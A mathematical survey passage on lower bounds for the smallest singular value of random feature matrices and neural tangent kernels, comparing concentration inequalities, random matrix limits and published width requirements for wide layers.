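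Tropp also derives Oliveira's theorem from the comparison, with better constants. To keep at least half of the mean in every direction, the bound needs a width of 96h² max{N, log(2N/δ)}, which lowers the requirement for the three ReLU inputs to about 35,000 neurons. Tropp states this result for columns with mean zero, but the proof does not use that assumption.

The method is most useful when one computes Z itself. Tropp does so for sparse random vectors, whose N entries are independent and mostly zero. If ζ entries are nonzero on average, a number of samples proportional to N is enough when ζ exceeds a multiple of log N, and below that the number grows like N log N/ζ. Sign neurons on N/2 mutually orthogonal pairs of inputs at angle θ behave in a similar way. After rescaling by K^(−1/2), each pair contributes one coordinate for the sum of its two signs and one for their difference, and the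 difference is nonzero only with probability θ/π. For each neuron, the variance E[(φᵀMφ)²] in these coordinates is at most that of three independent pieces:

- a random symmetric matrix with independent entries of moderate size
- a multiple of the identity
- a diagonal matrix with independent entries of standard deviation at most √(π/θ)

The symmetric matrix lowers the smallest eigenvalue by about 2√(N/m) and the diagonal one by √(2π log N/(θm)), relative to a mean of 1. The following width then suffices for σ_min(Φ)² ≥ mλ₀/2:

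m ≥ 4 ( 2√N + √(2π log N/θ) + √(2(3 + π/θ) log(2N/δ)) )²

Its order is N + log(N/δ)/θ, so the logarithm multiplies 1/θ instead of N/θ. This is a direct calculation, not a published result. The table gives the widths for 1,000 inputs in 500 such pairs, with θ = 1° and δ = 0.01. The bound mλ₀/2 actually needs roughly 10,000 neurons here, because each of the 500 pairs must be separated by at least half the expected number of neurons.

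| Method | Sufficient width | Guaranteed σ_min(Φ)² |
|---|---|---|
| Becchetti and colleagues, exact rank | 1.44 million | above 0 |
| Matrix Chernoff | 8 million | mλ₀/2 |
| Koltchinskii and Mendelson, at best | 33 billion | mλ₀/16 |
| Oliveira | 36 million | mλ₀/2 |
| Tropp, fourth moments only | 17 million | mλ₀/2 |
| Tropp, with Z computed | 130,000 | mλ₀/2 |

For general data, the obstacle is the variance of Z, which depends on E[σ(w · x_i) σ(w · x_j) σ(w · x_k) σ(w · x_l)] for every choice of four inputs. For sign or ReLU neurons, this expectation has no elementary formula when the four inputs are in general position. An upper bound on the variance would be enough, because a Gaussian matrix with larger variance also gives a valid comparison, but one would then have to bound the smallest eigenvalue of a Gaussian matrix with dependent entries. There appears to be no published calculation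 of this kind for activation columns on separated data. The theorem needs only finite fourth moments of the activations, so ReLU neurons need no truncation.

Tropp (2026), in *Comparison theorems for the extreme eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix*, proves a second comparison, in which the Gaussian matrix has the true variance of the Gram matrix instead of the larger raw second moment. This comparison adds two error terms that grow with R_−, the furthest that the eigenvalues of any single centred summand fall below zero. For activation columns rescaled by K^(−1/2), a summand is ψψᵀ − I, where ψ is the rescaled column. Its eigenvalues are never below −1, so R_− is at most 1 for any activation and any column length. Neither theorem is always better, but the newer one also allows the summands to have different distributions, so it covers layers whose neurons draw their weights from different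 distributions.

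## How close the bounds come to the true smallest singular value

The widths in the previous sections are sufficient, but none of the proofs gives the value of σ_min(Φ). Random matrix theory gives its limit in the proportional regime, where N, d and m grow together with fixed ratios. For a real layer this limit is only an approximation, but it contains no unknown constants.

*Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) points out that (1/m)ΦΦᵀ does not converge to the average kernel K in this regime, although it does when only m grows. Each entry still converges, but the N² small errors add up to an error in the eigenvalues that does not vanish.

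### Gaussian matrices

Let A be an N by m matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, with m ≥ N. The expectation of (1/m)AAᵀ is the identity, whose eigenvalues are all 1. In the proportional regime the eigenvalues of (1/m)AAᵀ instead spread over an interval from x₋ = (1 − √(N/m))² to x₊ = (1 + √(N/m))², with the density that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found in 1967:

ρ(x) = √((x − x₋)(x₊ − x)) / (2π(N/m)x)

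The table gives the lower edge x₋ and the condition number of A, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest.

| Width m | Smallest eigenvalue of (1/m)AAᵀ | Condition number of A |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | infinite |
| 1.1N | 0.002 | 42 |
| 2N | 0.086 | 5.8 |
| 4N | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 11.7N | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 100N | 0.81 | 1.2 |

At m = N the limit is zero, although a square Gaussian matrix has full rank with probability one. The density gives a rough estimate of the smallest eigenvalue. Near zero it is about 1/(π√x), so about 2N√x/π of the N eigenvalues lie below x. This count reaches one at x = π²/(4N²), which is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for 1,000 inputs.

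### The lower edge for any average kernel

The columns of Φ have dependent entries and covariance K, but a similar calculation works if, for each column φ_j and a fixed matrix M, φ_jᵀMφ_j is close to its mean tr(KM).

Let S = (1/m)ΦΦᵀ, take a number x below every eigenvalue of S, and let R = (S − xI)⁻¹. By definition SR = I + xR. Since S is the average of the matrices φ_jφ_jᵀ, the next step is to find φ_jφ_jᵀR for one neuron. Let R_j be the same inverse with neuron j left out of S. The Sherman–Morrison formula for rank-one changes gives

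φ_jφ_jᵀR = φ_jφ_jᵀR_j / (1 + q_j), with q_j = (1/m)φ_jᵀR_jφ_j

The vector φ_j is independent of R_j, so q_j is close to q = (1/m)tr(KR), which is the same for every neuron. Averaging over neurons then replaces φ_jφ_jᵀ by K, and the identity becomes KR/(1 + q) ≈ I + xR, or

R ≈ (K/(1 + q) − xI)⁻¹

A layer of finite width therefore behaves as if K were divided by 1 + q. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, proved this approximation for the expected inverse at negative x, with an error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√m. Their theorem covers any fixed inputs whose matrix has bounded norm, and any Lipschitz activation (one with bounded slope), including ReLU.

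The same equation locates the smallest eigenvalue. Let κ_1, …, κ_N be the eigenvalues of K and put t = x(1 + q). Eliminating q gives

x = t (1 − (1/m) Σ_i κ_i/(κ_i − t))

As x rises from zero, t rises with it, until the right-hand side reaches its maximum over 0 < t < λ₀. For larger x the equation has no solution of this kind, because x has reached the spectrum. The maximum is therefore the lower edge. If K is the identity, it occurs at t = 1 − √(N/m) and equals (1 − √(N/m))², as it should. For any other K, replacing every κ_i by λ₀ can only lower the right-hand side, so

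λ₀(1 − √(N/m))² ≤ lower edge ≤ λ₀

The smallest eigenvalue thus reaches λ₀/2 by m = 11.7N, however small λ₀ is. The Chernoff width, by contrast, depends on both 1/λ₀ and log N.

This depends on the columns having the property assumed above. The coupon-collector example, where each neuron responds to one input, lacks this property because q_j depends on which input that is. Sign neurons are an intermediate case when the inputs come in mutually orthogonal pairs, with angle θ between the two inputs in each pair. For these neurons, φ_jᵀK⁻¹φ_j has mean N and a relative fluctuation of about √(π/(2θN)), which is 30 percent for 1,000 inputs and an angle of one degree. The formula is accurate for such data only when N is much larger than 1/θ.

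### A linear part plus noise

For random inputs in high dimension, K has a simple form. Its power series in the cosines of the angles has coefficients a_k, and S_p = a_p + a_{p+1} + … denotes their tail. When N is proportional to d, the cosines are of order 1/√d. The off-diagonal entries of the terms of degree 2 and higher are then at most of order 1/d, too small to affect the spectrum except for a rank-one part in the direction of the constant vector. What remains of those terms is the diagonal, so

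K ≈ a_0 11ᵀ + a_1 G + S_2 I

where G holds the cosines. The Gaussian equivalent model turns this into a statement about Φ itself:

Φ ≈ c_0 (all-ones matrix) + c_1 UW + √S_2 Z

Here the rows of U are the normalised inputs, the columns of W are the weight vectors, and Z is an N by m matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, independent of W. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) writes the model in this form for centred activations, and *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* (2024) credits Sandrine Péché with a simple equivalent model of this kind. The nonlinear part of an activation is fixed once the weights are known, but it acts like noise because its values at two nearly orthogonal inputs are almost uncorrelated.

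The noise sets the floor of the spectrum. The linear part UW has rank at most d, so when N exceeds d there are at least N − d orthogonal directions u with uᵀU = 0. In those directions only the noise makes ‖Φᵀu‖ positive, apart from the constant term, which affects one direction. The smallest eigenvalue therefore satisfies, in the limit,

S_2(1 − √(N/m))² ≤ σ_min(Φ)²/m ≤ S_2(1 − √((N − d)/m))²

When N is below d, the linear part helps in every direction and λ₀ rises to S_2 + a_1(1 − √(N/d))².

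The floor S_2 is 0.363 for sign, 0.091 for ReLU and 0.027 for tanh, or 36, 18 and 7 percent of the mean squared activation. Tanh has the lowest floor because it is close to linear over the range where most Gaussian inputs fall, and a linear activation has a floor of zero.

### Convergence of the bulk and of the smallest eigenvalue

A theorem about the bulk of the spectrum gives the fraction of eigenvalues in each interval. It does not determine the smallest eigenvalue, because a single eigenvalue is only a fraction 1/N of the total. For example, if the data set contains one input twice, Φ has two identical rows and σ_min(Φ) = 0, but the limiting distribution is the same as without the duplicate. The theorem of Louart and colleagues on the limiting spectrum covers such data sets and describes only the bulk.

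Several other well-known results also concern only the bulk. Pennington and Worah first studied the spectrum of these matrices under Gaussian assumptions, and Benigni and Péché extended the results to light-tailed distributions, according to *Global law of conjugate kernel random matrices with heavy-tailed weights* (Guionnet and Piccolo, 2025). That paper treats heavy-tailed weights, which make the entries of Φ much more strongly correlated.

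Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved bulk convergence for smooth activations and nearly orthogonal inputs that need not have independent coordinates. For activations with mean zero and mean square one, their limit is the Marchenko–Pastur law for a covariance with eigenvalues (1 − b²) + b²g, where b is the mean slope of the activation and g runs over the eigenvalues of G. The constant 1 − b² is S_2. The predicted spectra agreed with those they computed on synthetic data and CIFAR-10. They warn in a footnote that the theorem does not imply convergence of the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

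Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, closed this gap for a class of activations. They showed that if the eigenvalues of G have no outliers, then for any ε > 0, every eigenvalue of (1/m)ΦΦᵀ eventually lies within ε of the limiting support. Together with bulk convergence, this implies that the smallest eigenvalue converges to the lower edge of the support. The theorem requires σ to have two bounded derivatives, and σ and σ″ to have mean zero under the Gaussian distribution. Smooth odd functions such as tanh meet the mean-zero condition, but the theorem does not cover ReLU or sign.

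Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic local law for non-separable sample covariance matrices*, replaced the conditions on the activation with a condition on the columns φ. Each quadratic form φᵀMφ must stay within about the Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F of its mean, as it does for a Gaussian vector. If the columns also have mean zero and K has bounded norm, they obtain the distribution of eigenvalues down to scales just above the spacing between neighbours, and they rule out outliers. It is not enough for every combination u · φ to have light tails. In their example, a Gaussian vector multiplied by a bounded random number has light tails in every direction but a different limiting spectrum.

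Ma and Misiakiewicz (2026) verified the condition for random feature models with Lipschitz activations, such as ReLU, in *The anisotropic local law for sample covariance matrices under quadratic-form concentration*. The nonzero mean of ReLU columns does not change the limit. Subtracting the average column removes a positive semidefinite matrix of rank one, so the smallest eigenvalue of the original matrix lies between the two smallest eigenvalues of the centred matrix, which have the same limit.

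### The bounds on one random data set

This comparison uses the data set from the earlier sections, 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere in 1,000 dimensions. For sign neurons λ₀ is about 0.36, compared with the lower bound of 0.2 from the Gershgorin argument. For tanh neurons it is about 0.027. The matrix G has 9,000 eigenvalues equal to zero, and the others lie between about 4.7 and 17.3. These eigenvalues determine every κ_i and therefore the lower edge at any width. The table shows the width at which each method first guarantees σ_min(Φ)² ≥ mλ₀/2, with δ = 0.01 for the three bounds. These are direct calculations. The theorem of Wang and colleagues justifies the exact value for tanh, but the same formula is used without a proof for sign neurons.

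| Method | Sign neurons | Tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Lower edge of the limiting spectrum | 108,000 | 108,000 |
| Matrix Chernoff | 3 million | 40 million |
| Matrix Bernstein, applied directly | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Hoeffding, entry by entry | 140 billion | 25 trillion |

The true width is about 10.8N for both activations, while the Chernoff width is 8N log(N/δ)/λ₀. The constant 8 is smaller than 10.8, so the overestimate comes from the other two factors. The logarithm contributes a factor of 13.8, and 1/λ₀ contributes 2.75 for sign and 36 for tanh. The Chernoff width is therefore too large by a factor of 28 for sign and about 370 for tanh. If N, d and m grow together, the logarithm is the only part of this overestimate that keeps growing, so the Chernoff width has the right power of N.

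The Bernstein bound is looser by a further factor of about ‖K‖/λ₀, which is 31 for sign neurons and 230 for tanh. Since ‖K‖ is of order N/d, this factor is constant in the proportional regime but becomes a power of N if d grows more slowly than N. Bounding the entries one at a time loses a factor of N.

The Chernoff bound contains a logarithm because it must also hold for the coupon-collector example. Tropp's comparison with a Gaussian matrix uses more information about the columns. For 1,000 orthogonal inputs and sign neurons, it gave a width within a factor of two of the true width.

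The bounds are also uninformative over a wide range of widths where σ_min(Φ) is already well above zero. With 20,000 sign neurons on the same data, the limiting formula gives σ_min(Φ)² ≈ 0.034m, or σ_min(Φ) ≈ 26. The Chernoff bound on the expected smallest eigenvalue becomes positive only at about 400,000 neurons.

### Widths close to the number of inputs

The limiting formula matters most near m = N, where the smallest singular value collapses. Test error peaks at the same width and falls again as the layer gets wider, a pattern known as double descent. Chen and Schaeffer (2021), in *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices*, linked the two for complex exponential features exp(i w · x). In their setting the inputs and the weights are Gaussian, with variances γ² and τ² per coordinate, and the width satisfies

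m ≥ C η⁻² N log(2N/δ) and √δ η (4γ²τ² + 1)^(d/4) ≥ N

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, all eigenvalues of (1/m)ΦΦ* lie within 3η of 1, where Φ* is the conjugate transpose of Φ. The constant C is at most 4 when N and m exceed 25. The factor (4γ²τ² + 1)^(−d/4) is the root mean square of an off-diagonal entry of K, so the second condition keeps K within η of the identity. With γ = τ = 2 and d = 44, this condition allows about 10¹⁸ inputs. An analogous result holds for m < N, with the roles of inputs and neurons exchanged.

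For m = N, they prove that the expected smallest eigenvalue is at most (4γ²τ² + 1)^(−d/4) + 1/N and the expected largest is at least 2 − 1/N. In high dimension, the first bound is about 1/N. This is enough to show that the condition number grows without limit, but the density estimate for square Gaussian matrices suggests that the smallest eigenvalue is much smaller, of order 1/N².

In the upper regime, guaranteeing a smallest eigenvalue of 1/2 takes η = 1/6. For 10,000 inputs and a total failure probability of 0.01, the theorem requires about 22 million neurons, whereas the limiting Marchenko–Pastur edge reaches 1/2 at 117,000 neurons. The theorem overestimates the width relative to this limit by a factor of about 190, which comes from a constant of about 12 and a logarithm of about 15. Chen and Schaeffer conclude that m/N needs to differ from 1 by only a logarithmic factor. The limiting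 theory suggests that a constant ratio is enough, such as m = 4N for a condition number near 3.

Their main experiment used N = 100 training points in d = 3 dimensions, up to m = 500 neurons and a linear target function. The condition number and the test error both peaked at m = N, with and without label noise, for both exponential and ReLU features. The lowest test error always occurred at m > N. The second condition of the theorem fails by a wide margin at d = 3, so these peaks also occur where the theorem does not apply.

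The formula for R also shows how high the peak should be. At x = 0 it gives 1/(1 + q) = 1 − N/m, and hence

(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ ≈ K⁻¹/(m − N)

If the labels contain independent noise of variance s², fitting them exactly adds a vector to the output weights whose expected squared length is s² tr(K⁻¹)/(m − N). When K is the identity, this is s²N/(m − N). If the features of a new input are also uncorrelated with unit variance, the noise raises the test error by the same amount. For N = 1,000 inputs, this increase is s² at m = 2,000 neurons, 10s² at 1,100 and 100s² at 1,010.

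The bound based on the smallest singular value overstates this effect. At 1,100 neurons, ‖y‖²/σ_min(Φ)² allows a squared length of about 420s² for labels made of noise alone, 42 times the expected value. Noise would reach the bound only if it pointed entirely along the left singular vector for σ_min(Φ), but random noise spreads over all N directions.

Two other experiments cover the region around m = N. *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model* (2020) plots the measured smallest eigenvalues of random feature Gram matrices against a Marchenko–Pastur prediction. At m = N, both the measured and predicted spectra have a long tail reaching down to zero. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2026) uses ReLU features to fit labels to 100 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and trucks, each with 3,072 dimensions.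 The training error fell to zero once the width passed 100, so the features could fit those labels at a width close to N, but the experiment does not measure σ_min(Φ).

### Sample sizes of order d²

The Gaussian equivalent model treats all terms of degree 2 and higher as noise, which is accurate when N is proportional to d. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied the regime where N and m both grow like d². Their equivalent model, which is more general than a linear part plus noise, replaces the features with Gaussian vectors that have the same mean and covariance, and treats the target function the same way.

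One experiment used ReLU features with d = 50 and N = 1,250. One target function depended on a single direction in input space, and the other was a random polynomial. The Gaussian model gave the same predictions for both. These were correct throughout for the random polynomial, but wrong for the single-direction target whenever the training loss or the test loss was not quadratic, because the fitted function then contains a multiple of the square of one Gaussian variable, which is not Gaussian. Adding this one non-Gaussian component to the model corrected the predicted errors.

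This failure does not show that the lower edge moves. The Gaussian model was still accurate with squared loss for both training and testing, where the predictions depend on the features through the inverse of the regularised Gram matrix. The covariance does change the edge, because at N of order d² the degree-2 term of K no longer acts like a multiple of the identity.

The off-diagonal entries of the degree-2 term fluctuate by about √2/d, as if the N inputs were random vectors in d²/2 dimensions. *Extremal Eigenvalues of Random Kernel Matrices with Polynomial Scaling* (2024) proves that for inner products of random tensors, the smallest and largest eigenvalues converge to the Marchenko–Pastur edges. Applied to the degree-2 term, this suggests

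λ₀ ≈ S_3 + a_2(1 − √(2N/d²))² for N up to d²/2

and λ₀ ≈ S_3 beyond that. For ReLU, a_2 is 0.080 and S_3 is 0.011. With 60,000 random inputs in 784 dimensions, λ₀ is therefore about 0.036 instead of the 0.091 that the linear model predicts. At about 307,000 inputs it is 0.011, eight times below the linear prediction. Odd activations such as sign and tanh have a_2 = 0, so their floor remains at S_2 until N is of order d³.

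The same reasoning applies at each higher degree. The degree-k term acts like a multiple of the identity as long as N is much smaller than d^k, so for N = d^r the floor is S_k, where k is the smallest integer greater than r. The Gershgorin argument needed a cut-off above 2r, which for ReLU and N = d^1.5 lowers the guaranteed constant from S_2 = 0.091 to S_4 = 0.011.

The finite-width theorems that place the smallest eigenvalue at the lower edge do not cover N of order d². Fan and colleagues require K to have bounded norm, but its linear part has norm of order N/d. Their condition on quadratic forms also fails for ReLU, because the squared length of a column varies with the length of its weight vector. This variation is about N/√(2d), which is of order √N when N is proportional to d but much larger than √N when N is proportional to d².

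## Jacobians and deeper layers

When training changes the hidden weights as well as the output weights, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian, replaces ΦΦᵀ. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the name and proved that at initialization this matrix tends to a fixed kernel as all layers become wide. At finite width, its smallest eigenvalue depends on more than the activations and can be positive even when the layers are far narrower than N.

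### The hidden weights of a two-layer network

For input x_i, the derivative of the output with respect to the output weight a_j is σ(w_j · x_i). The derivative with respect to the weight vector w_j is the d-dimensional vector a_j σ′(w_j · x_i) x_i. Let X be the N by d matrix of inputs, Φ′ the N by m matrix with entries σ′(w_j · x_i), and A the diagonal matrix of output weights. In the hidden-weight part of the Gram matrix, the entry for inputs i and k is the sum over j of a_j² σ′(w_j · x_i) σ′(w_j · x_k) (x_i · x_k). The last factor does not depend on j, so it comes out of the sum, and

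JJᵀ = ΦΦᵀ + (Φ′A²Φ′ᵀ) ∘ XXᵀ

where ∘ is the entrywise product. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, use this form for networks that train only the hidden weights, in which case the term ΦΦᵀ drops out. From here on, take output weights of +1 and −1, so that A² is the identity, and inputs of length one.

For ReLU, Φ′ is the feature matrix of step neurons. In the earlier example with two inputs at 60 degrees and four neurons, the calculation is short:

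```
Φ′Φ′ᵀ  =  [ 2  1 ]      XXᵀ  =  [ 1    0.5 ]      product  =  [ 2    0.5 ]
          [ 1  1 ]              [ 0.5  1   ]                  [ 0.5  1   ]
```

The smallest eigenvalue rises from 0.38 to 0.79 because the entrywise product shrinks the off-diagonal entries and leaves the diagonal unchanged. An inequality due to Schur guarantees that it never falls. For positive semidefinite P and Q, the smallest eigenvalue of P ∘ Q is at least the smallest eigenvalue of P times the smallest diagonal entry of Q. This holds because P − λ_min(P)I is positive semidefinite, and so is its entrywise product with Q.

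Let λ_J be the smallest eigenvalue of one neuron's expected contribution to the hidden-weight part. For two ReLU inputs at a small angle θ,

λ_J = 1/2 − cos θ (1/2 − θ/(2π)) ≈ θ/(2π)

whereas λ₀ for the ReLU features is about θ²/4. At one degree the two values are 0.0029 and 0.000076. The derivative of ReLU jumps at zero, so a neuron whose hyperplane passes between two close inputs gives them very different gradients, although its activations on them are both close to zero. Song's worst-case bound of order θ/√(log N) applies to this kernel, while three ReLU features can already force λ₀ down to order θ³.

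### Parameters against inputs

The hidden-weight part of J has md columns, so it can reach rank N once md ≥ N. For 10,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, this takes 10 neurons, whereas Φ needs 10,000. With ReLU, including the output weights doesn't increase the rank, because σ(t) = tσ′(t) makes column j of Φ a linear combination of the d columns of J that belong to w_j. Including the output weights can still raise the smallest eigenvalue.

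Matrix Chernoff shows how much of this saving survives as a lower bound. Neuron j contributes D_jXXᵀD_j, where D_j is the diagonal matrix with entries σ′(w_j · x_i). This matrix can have rank d, and if |σ′| ≤ B its norm is at most B²‖X‖², compared with a limit of order N for a column of activations. The inequality therefore gives a smallest eigenvalue of at least mλ_J/2 with probability 1 − δ once

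m ≥ 8B²‖X‖² log(N/δ) / λ_J

For inputs of length one, XXᵀ is the cosine matrix G, whose largest eigenvalue ‖X‖² is at least N/d. When the inputs spread evenly over all directions it is close to that minimum, and the condition becomes a requirement on md:

md ≥ 8B² N log(N/δ) / λ_J, up to the ratio of ‖X‖² to N/d

For the 10,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, ‖X‖² is about 17.3. The power series of the hidden-weight kernel has the step function's coefficients shifted up by one degree, which gives λ_J ≈ 0.21 for ReLU. With δ = 0.01, about 9,200 neurons are then sufficient, compared with 3 million for sign features on the same data. But 9,200 is still 920 times the minimum of 10 neurons from parameter counting.

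The reduction in m depends on the spread of the data. If all inputs share a large common component, as images with a nonzero average do, ‖X‖² is of order N and the Chernoff condition again requires m of order N.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi tested the parameter count by drawing 100 inputs uniformly from a sphere with random Gaussian labels. They varied m and d up to 25 and trained the hidden weights by gradient descent from ten random starts for each pair. With both softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and ReLU, the boundary between failure and success lay close to the curve md = N, where the network has as many trained parameters as inputs. With 200 inputs, it was closer still. The experiment measured whether training succeeds, not the smallest eigenvalue at the start, but the result agrees with the parameter count. Their convergence theorem requires many more parameters. For softplus neurons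 and random inputs on a sphere, with N between d and a constant times d², md must be at least a constant times N².

The theorem depends on the data through the second Khatri–Rao power of X because multiplying the degree-1 term of the derivative's kernel entrywise by XXᵀ gives a degree-2 term. The coefficient of this term is the square of E[zσ′(z)] for a standard Gaussian z. For tanh, this coefficient is zero because the derivative of tanh is even, so the argument has to use a higher Khatri–Rao power.

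Montanari and Zhong closed most of the gap at initialization in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020). They proved that the smallest eigenvalue for a two-layer network stays above a constant when md exceeds N by logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the data are uniform on a sphere and that d is at least of order m. When md is close to N, d must therefore be at least of order √N.

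### The published bounds side by side

According to Karhadkar and colleagues, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) extended the parameter count to deep networks. The widths may not grow much from one layer to the next, and the product of the last two hidden widths must exceed N by logarithmic factors, so layers of about √N neurons are enough. Banerjee and colleagues (2023) proved that a width linear in N, up to logarithms, suffices for deep networks with smooth activations.

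In the table, C and c are constants that differ from row to row, θ is the separation angle, and m is the common width of the hidden layers when a network has several. Each bound uses its own paper's scaling of weights and outputs.

| Result | Activation and depth | Data | Width needed | Lower bound | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, output-weight part only | bounded slope, two layers | length one, λ₀ > 0 | m ≥ CN log² N / λ₀ | about mλ₀/2 | order 1/N |
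| Montanari and Zhong | a general class, two layers | uniform on a sphere, d at least of order √N | md of order N, up to logs | constant | tends to 0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ReLU, deep | random, Lipschitz concentration | one layer with m ≥ CN log N log(N/δ) | order m of that layer | δ, plus terms from d and the other widths |
| Bombari and colleagues | smooth, deep | random, Lipschitz concentration | product of last two widths above N log⁸ N | order of that product | order exp(−log² m) |
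| Banerjee and colleagues | smooth, deep | positive kernel eigenvalue | m ≥ CN log² N | constant | order 1/m |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | ReLU, two layers | any separated inputs on a sphere, d ≥ 3 | m ≥ C‖X‖² d³ / θ², up to logs | θ²/d³, up to logs | δ |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | ReLU, deep, narrowing layers | the same | first layer m ≥ CNd³/θ⁴, up to logs | θ⁴/d³, up to logs | δ |
| Tsipory and colleagues | smooth and bounded, deep | equal length, λ₀ > 0 | m ≥ C(N/λ₀) log(N/λ₀) log N | order mλ₀ | exp(−cmλ₀ / (N log(N/λ₀))) |

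An appendix by Tsipory and colleagues surveys most of these results, but two of its entries need correcting. It lists Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's width of N log² N as a condition on the NTK, but their theorem at that width concerns ΦΦᵀ. It also gives Montanari and Zhong's condition as md log(md) > N, which would allow fewer parameters than inputs, in which case the matrix would be singular. The logarithm presumably belongs on the other side of the inequality.

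The first row is still relevant to the NTK of a network that trains both layers, because ΦΦᵀ is one of the two positive semidefinite terms of JJᵀ. The rows that need md of order N allow a smaller width but require stronger assumptions on the data, since they hold only for random inputs whose dimension grows with N.

### Why one wide layer is enough

In a deep network, number the hidden layers 1 to L − 1, with widths m_1, …, m_{L−1}, and set m_0 = d. Let Φ_k be the N by m_k matrix of activations in layer k, with Φ_0 = X. The chain rule gives the same structure as before, once for each layer of weights:

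JJᵀ = Φ_0Φ_0ᵀ ∘ B_1B_1ᵀ + Φ_1Φ_1ᵀ ∘ B_2B_2ᵀ + … + Φ_{L−1}Φ_{L−1}ᵀ ∘ B_LB_Lᵀ

Row i of B_{k+1} contains the derivatives of the output for input x_i with respect to the pre-activations of layer k + 1. Because B_L is a column of ones, the sum reduces to the earlier two-term formula when L = 2.

Nguyen and colleagues apply Schur's inequality to each term:

λ_min(JJᵀ) ≥ Σ_k σ_min(Φ_k)² · min_i ‖row i of B_{k+1}‖²

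All the terms are nonnegative, so one layer k with a well-conditioned Φ_k is enough, at any depth. The argument needs a width of order N only at this layer. The other factor involves one input at a time. The squared length of row i concentrates around its mean, with a failure probability exponentially small in the widths of the layers it passes through, so a union bound over the N inputs requires little more than log N neurons in each of those layers.

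The alternative is to show that the whole NTK is close to its infinite-width limit. Nguyen and colleagues use a published convergence rate for the individual entries to calculate that this approach requires a width of order N⁴ in every layer. The smallest eigenvalue of the limit scales with the squared length of the inputs and grows at most linearly with the depth.

Schur's inequality can be loose, however. In the two-layer case, it would bound the hidden-weight part by the smallest eigenvalue of one factor alone, which is zero when m and d are both below N, even though the product can have full rank when md ≥ N. The theorem therefore needs a layer of width N, whereas Bombari and colleagues need only two layers whose widths multiply to about N.

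### The features of layer k

It remains to bound σ_min(Φ_k) for the wide layer. Suppose the weights in layer l are Gaussian with variance β_l². Fix the weights of all layers before layer k. Then Φ_{k−1} is a fixed matrix, and Φ_k is an ordinary random feature matrix whose inputs are the rows of Φ_{k−1}. Its columns are independent, and its average kernel is

K_k = E[σ(Φ_{k−1}w) σ(Φ_{k−1}w)ᵀ]

with w drawn like the weight vectors of layer k. Call its smallest eigenvalue λ_k.

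The concentration step is the truncated Chernoff argument for ReLU, except that it discards neurons by the length of their columns. Let Q be β_k² times the sum of the squared entries of Φ_{k−1}, divided by λ_k. If

m_k ≥ C Q log(4Q) log(N/δ)

and m_k ≥ N, then σ_min(Φ_k)² ≥ m_kλ_k/4 with probability at least 1 − δ. The sum of squared entries is N times the typical squared length of a row. Hence Q is of order N provided that λ_k is a constant fraction of β_k² times that squared length, and the width becomes N log N log(N/δ).

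To bound λ_k, Nguyen and colleagues keep one term of the power series, of some even degree r. ReLU is homogeneous, so rows of different lengths only change the scale:

λ_k ≥ β_k² a_r λ_min((Φ_{k−1}Φ_{k−1}ᵀ)^∘r) / max_i ‖row i of Φ_{k−1}‖^(2r−2)

The matrix on the right is the Gram matrix of the r-th Khatri–Rao power of Φ_{k−1}. For raw inputs from a centred distribution, the rows are nearly orthogonal, and Gershgorin's theorem completes the argument. ReLU activations are never negative, though, so their inner products do not average to zero. In a wide first layer, two orthogonal inputs produce feature vectors with a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32. With 10,000 inputs, Gershgorin's theorem would then work only for r ≥ 9, and r would have to grow with log N.

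The remedy is to remove the shared direction by deleting from each row of Φ_{k−1} its component along μ, the mean feature vector over the data distribution. This projection can only lower the Gram matrix in the semidefinite order, and by the Schur product theorem the entrywise powers keep that order. A lower bound for the projected rows therefore also holds for the original rows. The conference version of the paper contained a mistake at this centring step, which Nguyen and colleagues corrected in August 2022 without changing the other results.

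The remaining step is to show that the centred rows are nearly orthogonal. If we fix x_j, the inner product of the centred features of x_i and x_j is a function of x_i with mean zero. By Lipschitz concentration of the data, it stays close to zero, on a scale set by its Lipschitz constant. The simplest bound on that constant, the product of the operator norms of all the weight matrices, is too large to allow arbitrary widths. Nguyen and colleagues instead use the fact that a ReLU network is linear wherever the set of active neurons stays the same. They bound the norm of the linear map for one activation pattern and take a union bound over all patterns. When the input is the narrowest layer, there are at most about m^d patterns, where m is the largest width, so the union bound adds only logarithmic factors. The cosine between two centred rows then has a typical size of at most 1/√M, up to logarithms,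 where M is the smallest of d, m_1, …, m_{k−1}.

Gershgorin's theorem requires N times the r-th power of this cosine to be small. In the theorem this appears as a failure term of

N² exp(−cM / N^(2/(r/2 − 0.1)))

with logarithms of the widths omitted. The input dimension and the earlier layers must therefore exceed a small power of N. With r = 10 the power is N^0.41, and with r = 40 it is N^0.10. Since the guaranteed eigenvalue is proportional to a_r, the smaller power has a price: a_r is 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ at degree 10 and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at degree 40.

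The result bounds σ_min(Φ_k)² from both sides:

c a_r d (m_1β_1²) … (m_kβ_k²) ≤ σ_min(Φ_k)² ≤ C d (m_1β_1²) … (m_kβ_k²)

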